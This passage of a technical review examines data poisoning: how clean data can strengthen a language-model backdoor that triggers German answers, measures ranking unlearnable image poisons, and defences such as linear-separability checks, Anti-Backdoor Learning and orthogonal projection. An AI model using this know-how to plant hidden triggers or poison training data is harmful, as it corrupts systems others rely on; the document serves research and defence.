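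- **Handwritten digits.** The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled 7. With 500 of these, a small classifier called other patched digits a 7 only 9.8% of the time. With 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 added, the figure was 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that has one feature for the task, such as continuing a list, and one for the trigger. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with speaking German. The task feature is much larger, so it takes most of the credit. Ordinary questions don't contain the task, and nothing happens. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which shifts the credit to the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

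$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is to train the network to use the task and the trigger, respectively, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$. With the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples.

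The mechanism here is nearly the same as with mixed images, though the result looks like the opposite. In both cases two features always occur together in the poisoned data, and clean examples show what happens when one is missing. A clean frog image is still labelled "frog" without the perturbation, so the network links the label to the picture. With lists, the network links German to the trigger, because clean lists have the task without the trigger and come from a model that doesn't speak German.

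The effect depends on clean data that resembles the poison. When general instructions replaced all the clean lists, the rate of German answers fell back to zero. Even with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones before it learned the backdoor at all. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, which the regression can't explain. The German backdoor never appeared when plain gradient descent replaced AdamW, a variant of Adam. Apart from the digit classifier, all the experiments involved fine-tuning small models, usually by training only a small set of added parameters, so it isn't known whether dilution has this effect in pretraining.

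Earlier studies mostly found that clean data weakens a poison or leaves it unchanged. Adding clean data probably strengthens only poisons whose trigger is hard to separate from the task. But for these poisons, any measure of learnability computed from the poisoned examples alone would be the same whether the backdoor works 0% or 72% of the time.

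## Ranking poisons by how learnable they are

The most reliable way to measure a poison's harm is to train a network on it and test the network on clean images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this takes one training run, plus almost no compute for the test. A measure that ranks poisons is useful for prediction only if it takes less compute than that run or doesn't require clean test images. Several proposed measures aren't useful for prediction because they start from a network that has already finished training on the poison, but they can still help explain why a poison worked.

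The ranking also depends on the victim network. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained several architectures on the same eight existing poisons. The order of harm on a ResNet-18 has a rank correlation of 1.00 with the order on a Wide ResNet, and 0.95 with the orders on a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, so the ranking is highly repeatable among large convolutional networks. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orders agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.) The correlation is only 0.24 with a vision transformer and 0.14 with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. A single score per poison therefore cannot predict all of these orders.

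The candidates differ a good deal in what they require:

| Measure | What it records | Clean images needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs to a loss threshold | How soon the training loss falls below a set level | None | About ten epochs of training for most poisons |
| Summed early loss | The total training loss over the first epochs | None | One to ten epochs |
| Linear separability | How well a linear classifier fits the perturbations | The originals, to isolate the perturbations | Training one linear classifier |
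| Distance-based separability | Whether images of one class lie closer to each other than to the rest | None | Seconds |
| Bayes error | How often similar images carry different labels | None | Comparing pairs of images |
| Mutual information | How much a poisoned image's features reveal about those of the original | The originals | A full training run, then the estimate |
| Sharpness-aware learnability | How much the loss changes when one layer's parameters shift | A clean training set, for comparison | Two full training runs |
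| Certified learnability | A limit on clean accuracy for networks near a trained one | A test set | A training run and about one GPU hour |

None of these predicts harm before the poison exists. Such prediction may be easier for targeted poisoning. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses a network's behaviour during clean training to predict which test images are hard to poison.

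### Adding up the early losses

The loss-threshold measure from the 2022 study counts the epochs until the training loss falls below 0.5. Suppose the losses over four epochs are 2.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 on one poison, and 2.3, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.1 on another. The loss falls below 0.5 at epoch 2 on the first and at epoch 4 on the second. The losses sum to 2.9 and 4.9, so both measures rank the first poison as faster to learn.

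The sum can separate poisons that cross the threshold in the same epoch. Losses of 2.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 cross at epoch 3, and so do losses of 2.3, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.1, but the sums are 3.4 and 4.4. Such ties were a problem in the 2022 study, where most of the poisons crossed within ten epochs. The sum also needs no arbitrary threshold, although one still has to decide how many epochs to include.

In one case the sum has an exact meaning as the length of a code. A sender wants to transmit the labels of a dataset to a receiver who already has the images. Both start with identical copies of an untrained network and follow the same training recipe. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a label that the network assigns probability $p$. The sender encodes the labels of the first batch this way, the receiver decodes them, and both train on the batch before moving on to the next.

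A poison that a network learns quickly makes the labels easy to compress. If the network never improved on random guessing, encoding the labels would take $\log_2 10$, or 3.3, bits per label, which comes to about 166,000 bits for 50,000 images. If the loss averages 0.6 over the first epoch, encoding them takes $0.6/\ln 2$, or 0.87, bits per label, or about 43,000 bits in total.

The summed loss equals a code length only if each batch is scored before the network trains on it, which limits the equality to the first epoch. From the second epoch on, the receiver already knows the labels, and a large network can eventually drive its training loss close to zero even on random labels, which no code can compress. A sum over ten epochs is therefore not a code length, though it is still a reasonable measure of learning speed.

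*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a related quantity, the area under the loss curve above its final level, as a rough measure of how much structure a model with limited computation extracts from its data. For the first two poisons above, the areas are 2.5 and 4.5. Neither this area nor summed loss measures whether the structure is useful for a particular task. For example, clean handwritten digits also give a low sum, but a network trained on them works well. The sums are therefore only useful for comparing altered copies of the same photographs.

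There is no clear evidence yet on how well summed loss ranks poisons. In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues plotted loss curves for many of their 25 poisons, but they analysed the crossing epochs rather than the summed losses.

Anyone who has clean test images can often do better than either measure. A ResNet-18 reaches its peak test accuracy early on many poisons, so testing it after each of the first ten or so epochs measures the peak directly and takes about as much work as measuring the speed. Early losses are mainly useful to people who don't have clean test images.

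### Separability and small probes

Linear separability can't rank effective poisons by how much they reduce accuracy. In a 2023 comparison by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, poisons with perfectly separable perturbations left a ResNet-18 with about 8% to 41% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested nine poisons and found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between the separability of the perturbations and the loss of accuracy. The correlation was 0.28 when they measured the separability of the whole poisoned images instead.

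A poison that a linear classifier can fit almost perfectly may do little harm even to that classifier. A linear classifier can fit 99.37% of images with error-minimising noise, yet one trained on such images still classified 32.09% of clean test images correctly, compared with 39.13% after clean training.

Measures that use no classifier may barely detect a poison. Guan and Loew (2021), in *A Novel Intrinsic Measure of Data Separability*, compare the distances between images of the same class with the distances from that class to all other images. For each class, they take the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, then average over classes. A score near zero means the classes are thoroughly mixed. Computing the score takes about 2.4 seconds for 4,000 CIFAR-10 images.

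Suppose a poisoner adds a different random pattern of ±8/255 to the images in each class. If colour values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, two photographs are typically about 19.6 apart. The patterns leave distances within a class unchanged and raise distances between classes to about 19.75, an increase of less than 1%. The score would barely change, even though training on this kind of noise can reduce a ResNet-18's test accuracy to chance.

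Zhang and colleagues count a dataset as less learnable when its Bayes error is higher. Error-minimising noise adds a shortcut that makes labels easier to predict, so by this measure it should make the data more learnable, but in practice it ruins the network. Their estimate of Bayes error is also hard to trust for images. It was accurate on a one-dimensional example, giving 0.1426 when the true value was 0.1427, but the theorem behind it weakens exponentially with the number of dimensions. With the 512 features of a ResNet-18, halving the width of the region over which images count as similar would require $2^{512}$ times as many images to keep the same error term.

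A small convolutional network looks like a more sensible probe, since two layers are enough to separate even autoregressive noise. One could train such a probe on each poison for an epoch and rank the poisons by the probe's summed loss.

However, in Zhu and colleagues' results, LeNet-5 trained on autoregressive noise still reached 73.33% accuracy on clean images, not far below the 80.68% it reached when trained on clean data, whereas a ResNet-18 fell to 17.41%. A network that can represent a shortcut evidently doesn't always learn it. LeNet-5's accuracy measures how much the poison harms the probe rather than how fast the probe learns it, so the proposal remains open. But the probe would probably have to tend to learn the same features as the victim, as well as use the same type of layer.

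### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues propose that effective poisons work by destroying the connection between what a network computes from a poisoned image and what it computes from the original. A network's features are the numbers that its last layer receives. Let $Z$ be the features of a clean image and $Z'$ those of its poisoned copy. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z,Z')=\int p(z,z')\,\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\,dz\,dz'.$$

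It is zero when $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent, so that knowing the features of a poisoned frog doesn't help predict those of the original frog. The features apparently come from the trained victim model, so the measure explains results after the fact rather than forecasting them.

Nobody can estimate mutual information well for hundreds of features at once, so Zhu and colleagues project the clean and poisoned features onto random directions, which leaves one number for each version of an image. They estimate the mutual information between these paired numbers from a histogram with 100 bins, then average over 2,000 projections and then over the ten classes. Three other estimators, based on smoothed densities, nearest-neighbour distances and a small neural network, gave different values but a similar trend.

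The absolute values probably mean little, because a joint histogram with 100 bins on each side has 10,000 cells, twice the number of training images in a CIFAR-10 class. With so few images per cell, even unrelated variables seem to share information. Differences between poisons are more trustworthy, as long as this bias is about the same for each.

With clean training data, the estimate was 0.7122 and a ResNet-18 reached 94.45% test accuracy. The table shows how far the estimate fell for each poison.

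| Poison | Test accuracy | Fall in mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 94.11% | 0.0375 |
| Error-minimising | 24.17% | 0.0722 |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 23.11% | 0.0996 |
| Error-minimising, hardened | 22.94% | 0.0832 |
| Autoregressive | 17.41% | 0.1500 |
| Stable error-minimising, a later hardened version | 14.78% | 0.1375 |
| Game-theoretic | 12.04% | 0.1227 |
| Ren and colleagues' transferable noise | 11.25% | 0.1028 |
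| Error-maximising | 11.21% | 0.1251 |
| Zhu and colleagues' own poison | 9.95% | 0.2153 |

Zhu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the fall in mutual information and the loss of accuracy. They computed it from ten rows, two of which are too easy to rank, because one is harmless random noise and the other, the last poison, comes from a method designed to lower mutual information. Without those two rows the correlation is about 0.57, and randomly shuffled ranks would do at least as well roughly 8% of the time.

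The comparison with linear separability is also slightly uneven, because the 0.03 comes from nine rows without random noise. Mutual information scores 0.70 on those nine. Separability of the perturbations scores −0.17 on the eight poisons that are not Zhu and colleagues' own, so mutual information is clearly the better measure.

The paper's results for other training recipes allow a further check on the same eight poisons. The rank correlation is only 0.29 with Cutout, which leaves most of the poisons about as harmful as before. It is 0.76 with a defence that picks the augmentations that raise training loss most. That defence makes half of the eight almost harmless, but three still lower accuracy by more than 20 points. Mutual information seems better at separating poisons that work from those that fail than at ranking the ones that work.

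The drop in mutual information also can't be used to compare harm across training methods. Error-minimising noise lowered mutual information by 0.0722 in ordinary training and by 0.0731 in adversarial training, but accuracy fell by 70 points in ordinary training and by only half a point in adversarial training.

### Deeper networks lose more information

Zhu and colleagues found that poisons remove more mutual information from deeper networks. In a linear classifier, the features are the colour values, so the 8/255 limit on a perturbation restricts how much information it can remove. In a deeper network, later layers can amplify a small change. Error-minimising noise reduced mutual information by 0.0372 in a linear classifier and 0.0722 in a ResNet-18, and reduced accuracy by 7 and 70 points respectively.

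Most of the second trend comes from differences in the networks' accuracy on clean data. Across the six architectures, clean accuracy rose from 39% to 94%, while accuracy after poisoning fell only from 32% to 24%. The network with the highest clean accuracy lost 70 points, but the one with the lowest had only 39 points to lose.

ResNets with 18 to 152 layers make a better comparison because they all reach about 95% accuracy on clean data. For these networks, the drop in mutual information grew from 0.0722 to 0.0886, but accuracy after poisoning fell only from 24.17% to 23.32%. Depth seems to increase the loss of information, but the extra loss does little further harm to networks that are accurate on clean data.

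### A poison built to remove information

Gradient descent on an estimate of mutual information gives biased results, so Zhu and colleagues look for a simpler target. They prove an upper bound on mutual information that depends on how much the features of poisoned images vary within each class, as measured by their covariance. If the features of all poisoned frogs are nearly identical, they can carry little information about individual frogs. The proof assumes that the features of each class roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. The bound also contains a term that depends on the poisoning method, but the researchers treat this term as constant. That is acceptable when designing one poison, but the term can differ between methods, so covariance alone can't rank their poisons.

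The attack alternates between training a surrogate on the poisoned images and adjusting the perturbations so that the surrogate's features become more similar within a class and less similar between classes. Generating the poison for CIFAR-10 takes about 3.6 hours, and a ResNet-18 trained on it reaches only 9.95% accuracy. Accuracy is still only 10.49% when the perturbation limit is halved to 4/255. Adversarial training with a limit of 6/255 raises accuracy to only 45.55%, compared with 85.42% for error-minimising noise, though JPEG compression restores it to about 81%.

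The attack's strength doesn't show that the explanation that inspired it is correct, because perturbations that pull each class together and push the classes apart are also excellent shortcuts. A linear classifier can fit 99.89% of them.

A more direct test added a penalty on mutual information to existing methods. The penalty strengthened error-minimising noise, lowering the victim's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. With the penalty, this noise reduced mutual information by 0.1786. The ordinary error-maximising poison reduced it by only 0.1251 but left accuracy lower, at 11.21%. Removing more information can evidently strengthen a given poison, but a poison that removes more information than another isn't always more harmful.

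### Speed and lost information give opposite rankings

Mutual information shows how much of the picture's content is missing from the trained network's features, but not how soon the network stopped using it. Five poisons have published figures for both. Liu and colleagues measured how many epochs passed before the gradients from poisoned and clean images diverged, and Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) measured peak accuracy. The last two columns come from Zhu, Miao and colleagues.

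| Poison | Epochs to divergence | Peak test accuracy | Fall in mutual information | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 1 | 40.80% | 0.0722 | 24.17% |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 2 | 45.01% | 0.0996 | 23.11% |
| Error-minimising, hardened | 3 | 41.53% | 0.0832 | 22.94% |
| Error-maximising | 4 | 62.03% | 0.1251 | 11.21% |
| Autoregressive | 5 | 65.70% | 0.1500 | 17.41% |

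The faster poisons have lower peak accuracy but higher final accuracy. The number of epochs has a rank correlation of 0.9 with peak accuracy and −0.9 with final accuracy. Mutual information matches final accuracy much better than peak accuracy, and ranking the five poisons by it exactly reverses their order by peak accuracy.

A sample of five poisons is weak evidence, especially because the figures come from three papers and final accuracy varies with the training recipe. With the final accuracies from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 2023 experiments instead, the second correlation weakens from −0.9 to −0.6 but stays negative. The claim that faster poisons do more harm therefore seems to depend on measuring harm by peak accuracy, at least among poisons that already work well.

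### Certified limits on accuracy

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, want a guarantee instead of a prediction. They define the true learnability of a poisoned dataset as the highest clean accuracy that any training method could get from it. Computing this would mean searching every parameter setting that training could produce, so they certify a limit for networks near a surrogate:

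1. Train a surrogate on the poison.
2. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter, and test the altered network on clean images.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the accuracies.
4. Read off the accuracy at the quantile $\bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and add a small allowance for sampling error.

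The guarantee covers networks made by moving the surrogate's parameters a distance of up to $\eta$ and then adding the same kind of noise. With probability at least $q$, such a network's accuracy is no higher than the limit. For $q=0.9$, $\sigma=0.8$ and $\eta=1$, the quantile is about 0.994, so the limit is close to the highest of the 1,000 results.

The certificate ranks poisons poorly. At these settings, the limits on CIFAR-10 were 13.43% for a poison designed to lower the certificate, 13.65% for the one-pixel poison and 14.33% for error-minimising noise. At $\eta=0.2$, the one-pixel poison had the lowest limit. The limits differ by a percentage point or less, and their order depends on the setting. All three poisons were class-wise because the surrogates did not converge well on sample-wise noise.

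The guarantee may also have little bearing on the networks people actually train. Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on their poison and found that corresponding parameters differed between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 11 million parameters, this adds up to a distance of about 33, far more than $\eta=1$. They argue that the noise covers such differences, since it changes each parameter by much more than 0.01. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every parameter puts almost all the sampled networks about 830 away from the surrogate. The sample therefore contains essentially no networks at a distance of 33, and a limit that holds for the sample needn't hold for trained networks at that distance.

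A recovery test by Wang and colleagues shows how much random sampling can miss. They fine-tuned a surrogate trained on error-minimising noise, using a fifth of the clean training images and keeping its parameters within a distance of 2.0. Its accuracy rose from below 15% to nearly 60%. With their own poison, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 10.68% to 12.98%. However, the surrogate for their own poison had trained with noise on its parameters and the other had not, so the difference may come from the surrogates as much as from the poisons.

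Ye and colleagues also study small changes to a trained network's weights, but they measure the effect on its training loss. For each layer, they search for the weight shift of length at most 0.05 that changes the loss most, and call the size of that change in loss sharpness-aware learnability. A small value means the layer has little left to learn from the data. Their score for a whole poison, the unlearnable distance, compares these values between a poisoned and a clean network.

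Most poisons lowered the values, but the error-maximising one did not. Since that poison still greatly reduces accuracy, the score can't predict accuracy. Ye and colleagues treat it as a conventional attack rather than a truly unlearnable dataset, which fits the useful features it leaves in the network. They also found that the poisons they tested did very little harm on Taskonomy, a dataset with labels for several tasks at once, so a poison's strength in classification may not carry over to tasks such as outlining objects.

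### What a fair comparison would need

The most convincing test of a measure uses poisons made by other people. Researchers have tested linear separability, mutual information and sharpness-aware learnability on a range of such poisons. They have also tested the loss threshold this way, although 14 of the 25 poisons in that study were noises that the researchers hoped networks would learn quickly. Wang and colleagues tested their certificate on two earlier poisons. Zhang and colleagues used the Bayes error mainly to build and assess their own poison. Neither summed early loss nor Guan and Loew's index seems to have a published test on poisons.

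A fair comparison would compute every measure on the same files and train every victim several times with the same recipe. It would report peak and final accuracy separately, since speed and mutual information can rank the poisons differently. It would also include at least one vision transformer and one pretrained network, because each can change how the poisons rank by harm.

The number of poisons matters too. With eight, a measured correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value between about −0.2 and 0.9. With 25, the range would be roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The sample should include harmless poisons, but the correlation among the harmful ones should also be reported separately, because a measure could otherwise score well just by distinguishing random noise from harmful poisons.

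Each measure should also have to beat the simple baseline of training the victim model for ten epochs and testing it on a few hundred clean images. That baseline will be hard to improve on for predicting peak accuracy.

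## Detecting poisoned data by how easily it is learned

If networks learn poisons unusually quickly, a defender may be able to find a poison by looking for data that is too easy to learn. The task depends on where the data came from. A scraper with one owner's photographs wants to know whether the owner altered all of them, while a company training on images from thousands of contributors wants to find a few hundred bad images among many good ones. Judging a whole dataset has proved much easier than picking out single images.

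In either case the defender sees only the published images. Many separability results come from subtracting each clean original from its poisoned copy, but a defender who had the originals could train on those instead.

### Data that simple networks fit too well

Zhu and colleagues (2023) look for poisoned data using networks too simple to learn much from photographs. A linear classifier fits only 46.53% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images. If it fits nearly all the images in a similar dataset, it has probably learned something other than the objects in them.

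They support this with a theorem about class-wise noise. Suppose a poisoner gives each class its own random pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ and adds it to every image in the class. The theorem says that if the images have enough colour values, a linear classifier can almost certainly sort the poisoned images perfectly, photographs included. The proof uses the patterns themselves as the classifier's weights. With $d$ colour values, an image's own pattern adds $d\epsilon^2$ to the score for its class, while the photograph's contribution grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. For $N$ images in $C$ classes, the probability of perfect separation is at least

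$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$, this comes to about −845,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, the bound would be positive only if the images were larger than about 290 by 290 pixels. A companion theorem for region noise replaces $d$ with the number of regions and gives an even weaker bound. The bounds are loose because they must hold for any images. In practice, a classifier built from the patterns correctly sorted 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

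To test a suspect dataset, the defender trains a small network on it and treats the data as poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%. This can be a linear classifier or a two-layer network with as many hidden units as there are colour values. The two-layer version is useful because random crops and mirroring can break linear separability. A three-layer network would be too powerful, since it also fits clean photographs well.

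In their other test, Zhu and colleagues darken part of the dataset by subtracting 0.5 from every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They train a ResNet-18 on the darkened images and measure its accuracy on the rest, which are unaltered. A network trained on darkened clean photographs recognises ordinary ones poorly. However, a network can still recognise most perturbations, because a uniform shift leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels intact. Adding 0.5 instead gives similar results.

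Hapuarachchi and Xiong repeated the linear check in 2026 using logistic regression. The table shows both sets of linear results on CIFAR-10, along with Zhu and colleagues' other two tests. The last two poisons are new here: one blurs the images in each class with a filter specific to that class, and the other targets networks that learn without labels.

| Poison | Linear, 2023 | Linear, 2026 | Two-layer network | Darkened images |
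|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.53% | 48.04% | 57.33% | 49.08% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.77% | 97.85% |
| One-pixel | 99.94% | 100% | 99.78% | 98.66% |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 97.39% | 99.79% | 99.13% | 90.82% |
| Error-maximising | 80.48% | 76.12% | 98.52% | 99.96% |
| Error-minimising, hardened | 78.49% | 77.82% | 99.41% | 99.10% |
| Autoregressive | 46.96% | 48.75% | 96.75% | 90.96% |
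| Class-wise blurring | 97.89% | not tested | 80.40% | 13.62% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 47.49% | not tested | 56.87% | 81.31% |

Zhu and colleagues tested 30 poisoned datasets based on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. At the 70% threshold, the linear classifier missed six, while the two-layer network and the darkening test missed one each. They write that each of the last two tests detects every poison, but their fuller results show that the two-layer network misses contrastive poisoning and the darkening test misses blurring. Because the two tests miss different poisons, running both would have caught all 30.

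Zhu and colleagues and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues both tested the poisoned images themselves in 2023, although Hapuarachchi and Xiong write that earlier studies had tested only the perturbations. The results in the three papers differ sharply for one poison. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier could fit only 31.48% of the neural tangent images, compared with 97.39% and 99.79% in the other two papers, and none of the three explains the difference. The teams may have used different releases of the poison, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues mention a complication with the order of the images in the public files.

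The higher figures are more believable because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' own method for removing this poison works, and it depends on a linear classifier finding the poison in whole images. If those figures are right, neural tangent images aren't evidence against the linear separability hypothesis, though autoregressive ones still are.

Detection gets harder when only part of the dataset is poisoned. The darkening test scored 77.53% when 60% of the images had class-wise per-pixel noise, but only 53.07% when 20% did, close to the 49.08% for clean data. Zhu and colleagues consider their method reliable when about 60% or more of the data is poisoned. Smaller shares usually reduce the accuracy of the victim's model only slightly anyway.

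### Easy data that nobody has poisoned

High training accuracy is suspicious only if the clean task is hard. A linear classifier fits more than 90% of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, so a 70% threshold would flag clean data. Accidental shortcuts can also cause untampered data to be flagged, since a simple network could easily fit photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Flagging these photographs would still be useful, because a network trained on them might fail on other backgrounds, but it would not show that anyone had tampered with them.

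Zhu and colleagues report no false alarms at the 70% threshold, but they tried only three clean datasets, all of them hard for simple networks. With no false alarms in three tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level.

A defender with a few hundred clean images can avoid such false alarms by testing the full-sized network on those images. The simple-network tests are most useful to a defender who has no clean images but knows roughly how hard the task should be.

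### Isolating the images a network learns first

Backdoors are a natural test case for detecting individual poisoned images, because the poisoner usually alters only a small part of the data. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) put triggers on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, using nine attacks. The average loss fell faster on triggered images than on clean ones for all nine attacks, and for six of them the loss on triggered images was almost zero after two epochs.

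Discarding the images with the lowest loss works badly as a defense, because individual losses vary widely around the average. Some triggered images keep a high loss, and by about epoch 20 many clean images have a low one. When Li and colleagues took the 1% of images with the lowest loss at that point, only 26% of them carried the trigger, compared with the 10% expected from choosing at random.

Their solution is to stop clean images from reaching a low loss. If $\ell$ is the loss on an image, they train the network to minimise

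$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell,\qquad\gamma=0.5.$$

While $\ell$ is above 0.5, this is ordinary training. Once it falls below 0.5, the sign flips and the next update pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images stays near the threshold, while the loss on triggered images falls so fast that many of them end up well below it. With this change, all of the isolated 1% carried the trigger on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. These figures are for BadNets, an attack that uses a small fixed patch. In a comparison on six attacks, Li and colleagues' method isolated triggered images more precisely than two earlier detection methods, which did poorly on four of the six.

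The whole procedure takes 100 epochs:

1. Train for 20 epochs with the modified loss, then set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
2. Train normally on all the data for 60 epochs, which restores accuracy on clean images.
3. For the last 20 epochs, raise the loss on the isolated images while continuing to lower it on the rest.

The defence depends on its last stage, which makes the network unlearn the backdoor. Retraining from scratch without the 500 isolated images left the patch backdoor working 100% of the time, because 4,500 triggered images remained. Unlearning the same 500 images reduced its success rate to 3.04%. This small number can be enough because the network learns the same link between trigger and class from every triggered image, so breaking the link for some images weakens it for all of them.

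The defence cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.73% to 7.69%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 83.55% to 84.76%. It did worst against an attack that builds its trigger from ordinary image features, which still succeeded 29.81% of the time. It also weakened when most of the data was poisoned. With triggers on 70% of the images, two of the four attacks tested still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

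Later work keeps the unlearning stage but picks the suspect images differently. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) scores each image by the size of a mask marking the part the network relies on, which tends to be small if the network is responding to a trigger. It then unlearns the 2.5% of images with the smallest masks while training on the 70% with the largest. This score doesn't require the network to learn the trigger early, so a trigger that is learned slowly wouldn't automatically escape detection.

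Anti-Backdoor Learning doesn't apply directly to availability poisoning. Availability poisons use perturbations linked to every class, so there is no single association between a perturbation and a class to remove. If the poisoner has altered every image, there are also no clean images to compare the poisoned ones with.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Poisoned images are usually rare, which makes them hard to flag individually. Suppose 1% of a 50,000-image dataset is poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned images but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

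| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clean | 2,475 | 47,025 | 49,500 |
| Total | 2,925 | 47,075 | 50,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,925 flags are right, or about 15%. For 90% of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 50 clean images, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. If a tenth of the data were poisoned, about two-thirds of the original detector's flags would be right.

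Deleting everything the detector flags also wouldn't make the data safe. According to Li and colleagues, some powerful backdoors still work with only 50 or 100 triggered images, and 50 would remain here. If the detector looks for low loss, the deleted clean images would be disproportionately easy. Losing them may not hurt much, since easy images tend to be redundant, but it could matter if they came mostly from one class.

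Anti-Backdoor Learning largely avoids this problem because it needs to find only a small, nearly pure sample of the triggered images. Unlearning that sample also corrects what the network learned from the rest. When Li and colleagues ran the method on clean CIFAR-10, all 500 isolated images were false alarms, yet test accuracy fell only from 89.12% to 88.41%. On clean traffic signs and a clean subset of ImageNet, it fell by about 1.5 percentage points. A defender could reasonably accept losses this small without knowing whether the data was poisoned.

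### Taking the shortcut out of the images

A defender who believes a whole dataset is poisoned can try to remove the perturbations. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' method, orthogonal projection, exploits the shortcut's simplicity. It first trains a linear classifier on the poisoned images for 20 epochs, which produces a matrix $W$ with one column of 3,072 weights for each of the ten classes. For class-wise noise, these columns look much like the original noise patterns.

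The method then factors $W$ as $QR$. The ten columns of $Q$ are perpendicular to each other, have length one, and span the same space as the columns of $W$. Each image $x$ becomes

$$x_r=x-QQ^\top x,$$

which has no component in any direction that the classifier used. This removes ten of the image's 3,072 dimensions. The defender then trains an ordinary network on what is left.

The table compares projection with adversarial training on a ResNet-18. The similarity column shows the average cosine similarity between perturbations in the same class, which Zhu and colleagues measured. This similarity is 1 by definition for class-wise noise.

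| Poison | Similarity within a class | No defence | Projection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 94.37% | 90.16% | 87.16% |
| Per-pixel noise, class-wise | 1 | 10.03% | 90.37% | 86.36% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 1 | 14.49% | 89.98% | 85.56% |
| 4 regions, class-wise | 1 | 10.32% | 86.87% | 85.74% |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 0.78 | 40.78% | 82.21% | 84.85% |
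| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 0.12 | 24.56% | 65.17% | 85.64% |
| Error-maximising | 0.03 | 7.96% | 14.74% | 85.32% |
| Autoregressive | 0.00 | 13.77% | 13.03% | 84.09% |

Projection works better when the perturbations within a class are more alike, because projecting out one direction per class can remove a pattern that all the images share, but not thousands of different patterns. The neural tangent attack is nominally sample-wise, but its perturbations are nearly the same throughout a class, so projection undoes most of its effect. On the one-pixel poison, projection raises accuracy from 15.35% to 87.94%, while accuracy is 11.77% with adversarial training.

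Subtracting each class's average image is even simpler, but it left accuracy at about 13% on both the one-pixel poison and Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise. The defender doesn't know the class of a test image, so can't make the same correction at test time. The subtraction may also create a new shortcut, because it changes every image in a class in the same way.

Projection can badly damage clean data. On CIFAR-100, where it removes 100 dimensions instead of ten, it lowered clean accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%. Images with per-pixel noise reached 51.23% after projection, presumably because the classifier had learned the noise instead of useful features. It would therefore be unwise to apply projection as a precaution to small images with many classes, though larger images have more dimensions to spare.

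Other methods can remove poisons that aren't linear. Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried nonlinear changes such as blurring and thresholding, and got more than twice the accuracy of projection on autoregressive noise and on hardened error-minimising noise. They searched for these changes using accuracy on clean test images, which not every defender has.

Dang and colleagues (2026) automate the search by letting a surrogate model learn the shortcut, then looking for image changes that raise its loss. With a ResNet-18, this gave 80.0% accuracy on error-minimising noise, compared with 77.29% when they chose from the same changes at random. On the neural tangent attack it gave 85.88%, compared with 80.28%. But random choice did better on autoregressive noise and DeepConfuse, two poisons they had not used in the search, so a defence that learns to break one shortcut may be too specialised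 to break another.

### Whether a poison can hide by being harder to learn

If effective poisons have to be easy to learn, a poisoner could avoid these defences only by making the poison less harmful. The evidence for this trade-off varies with how the poisoner tries to hide the poison.

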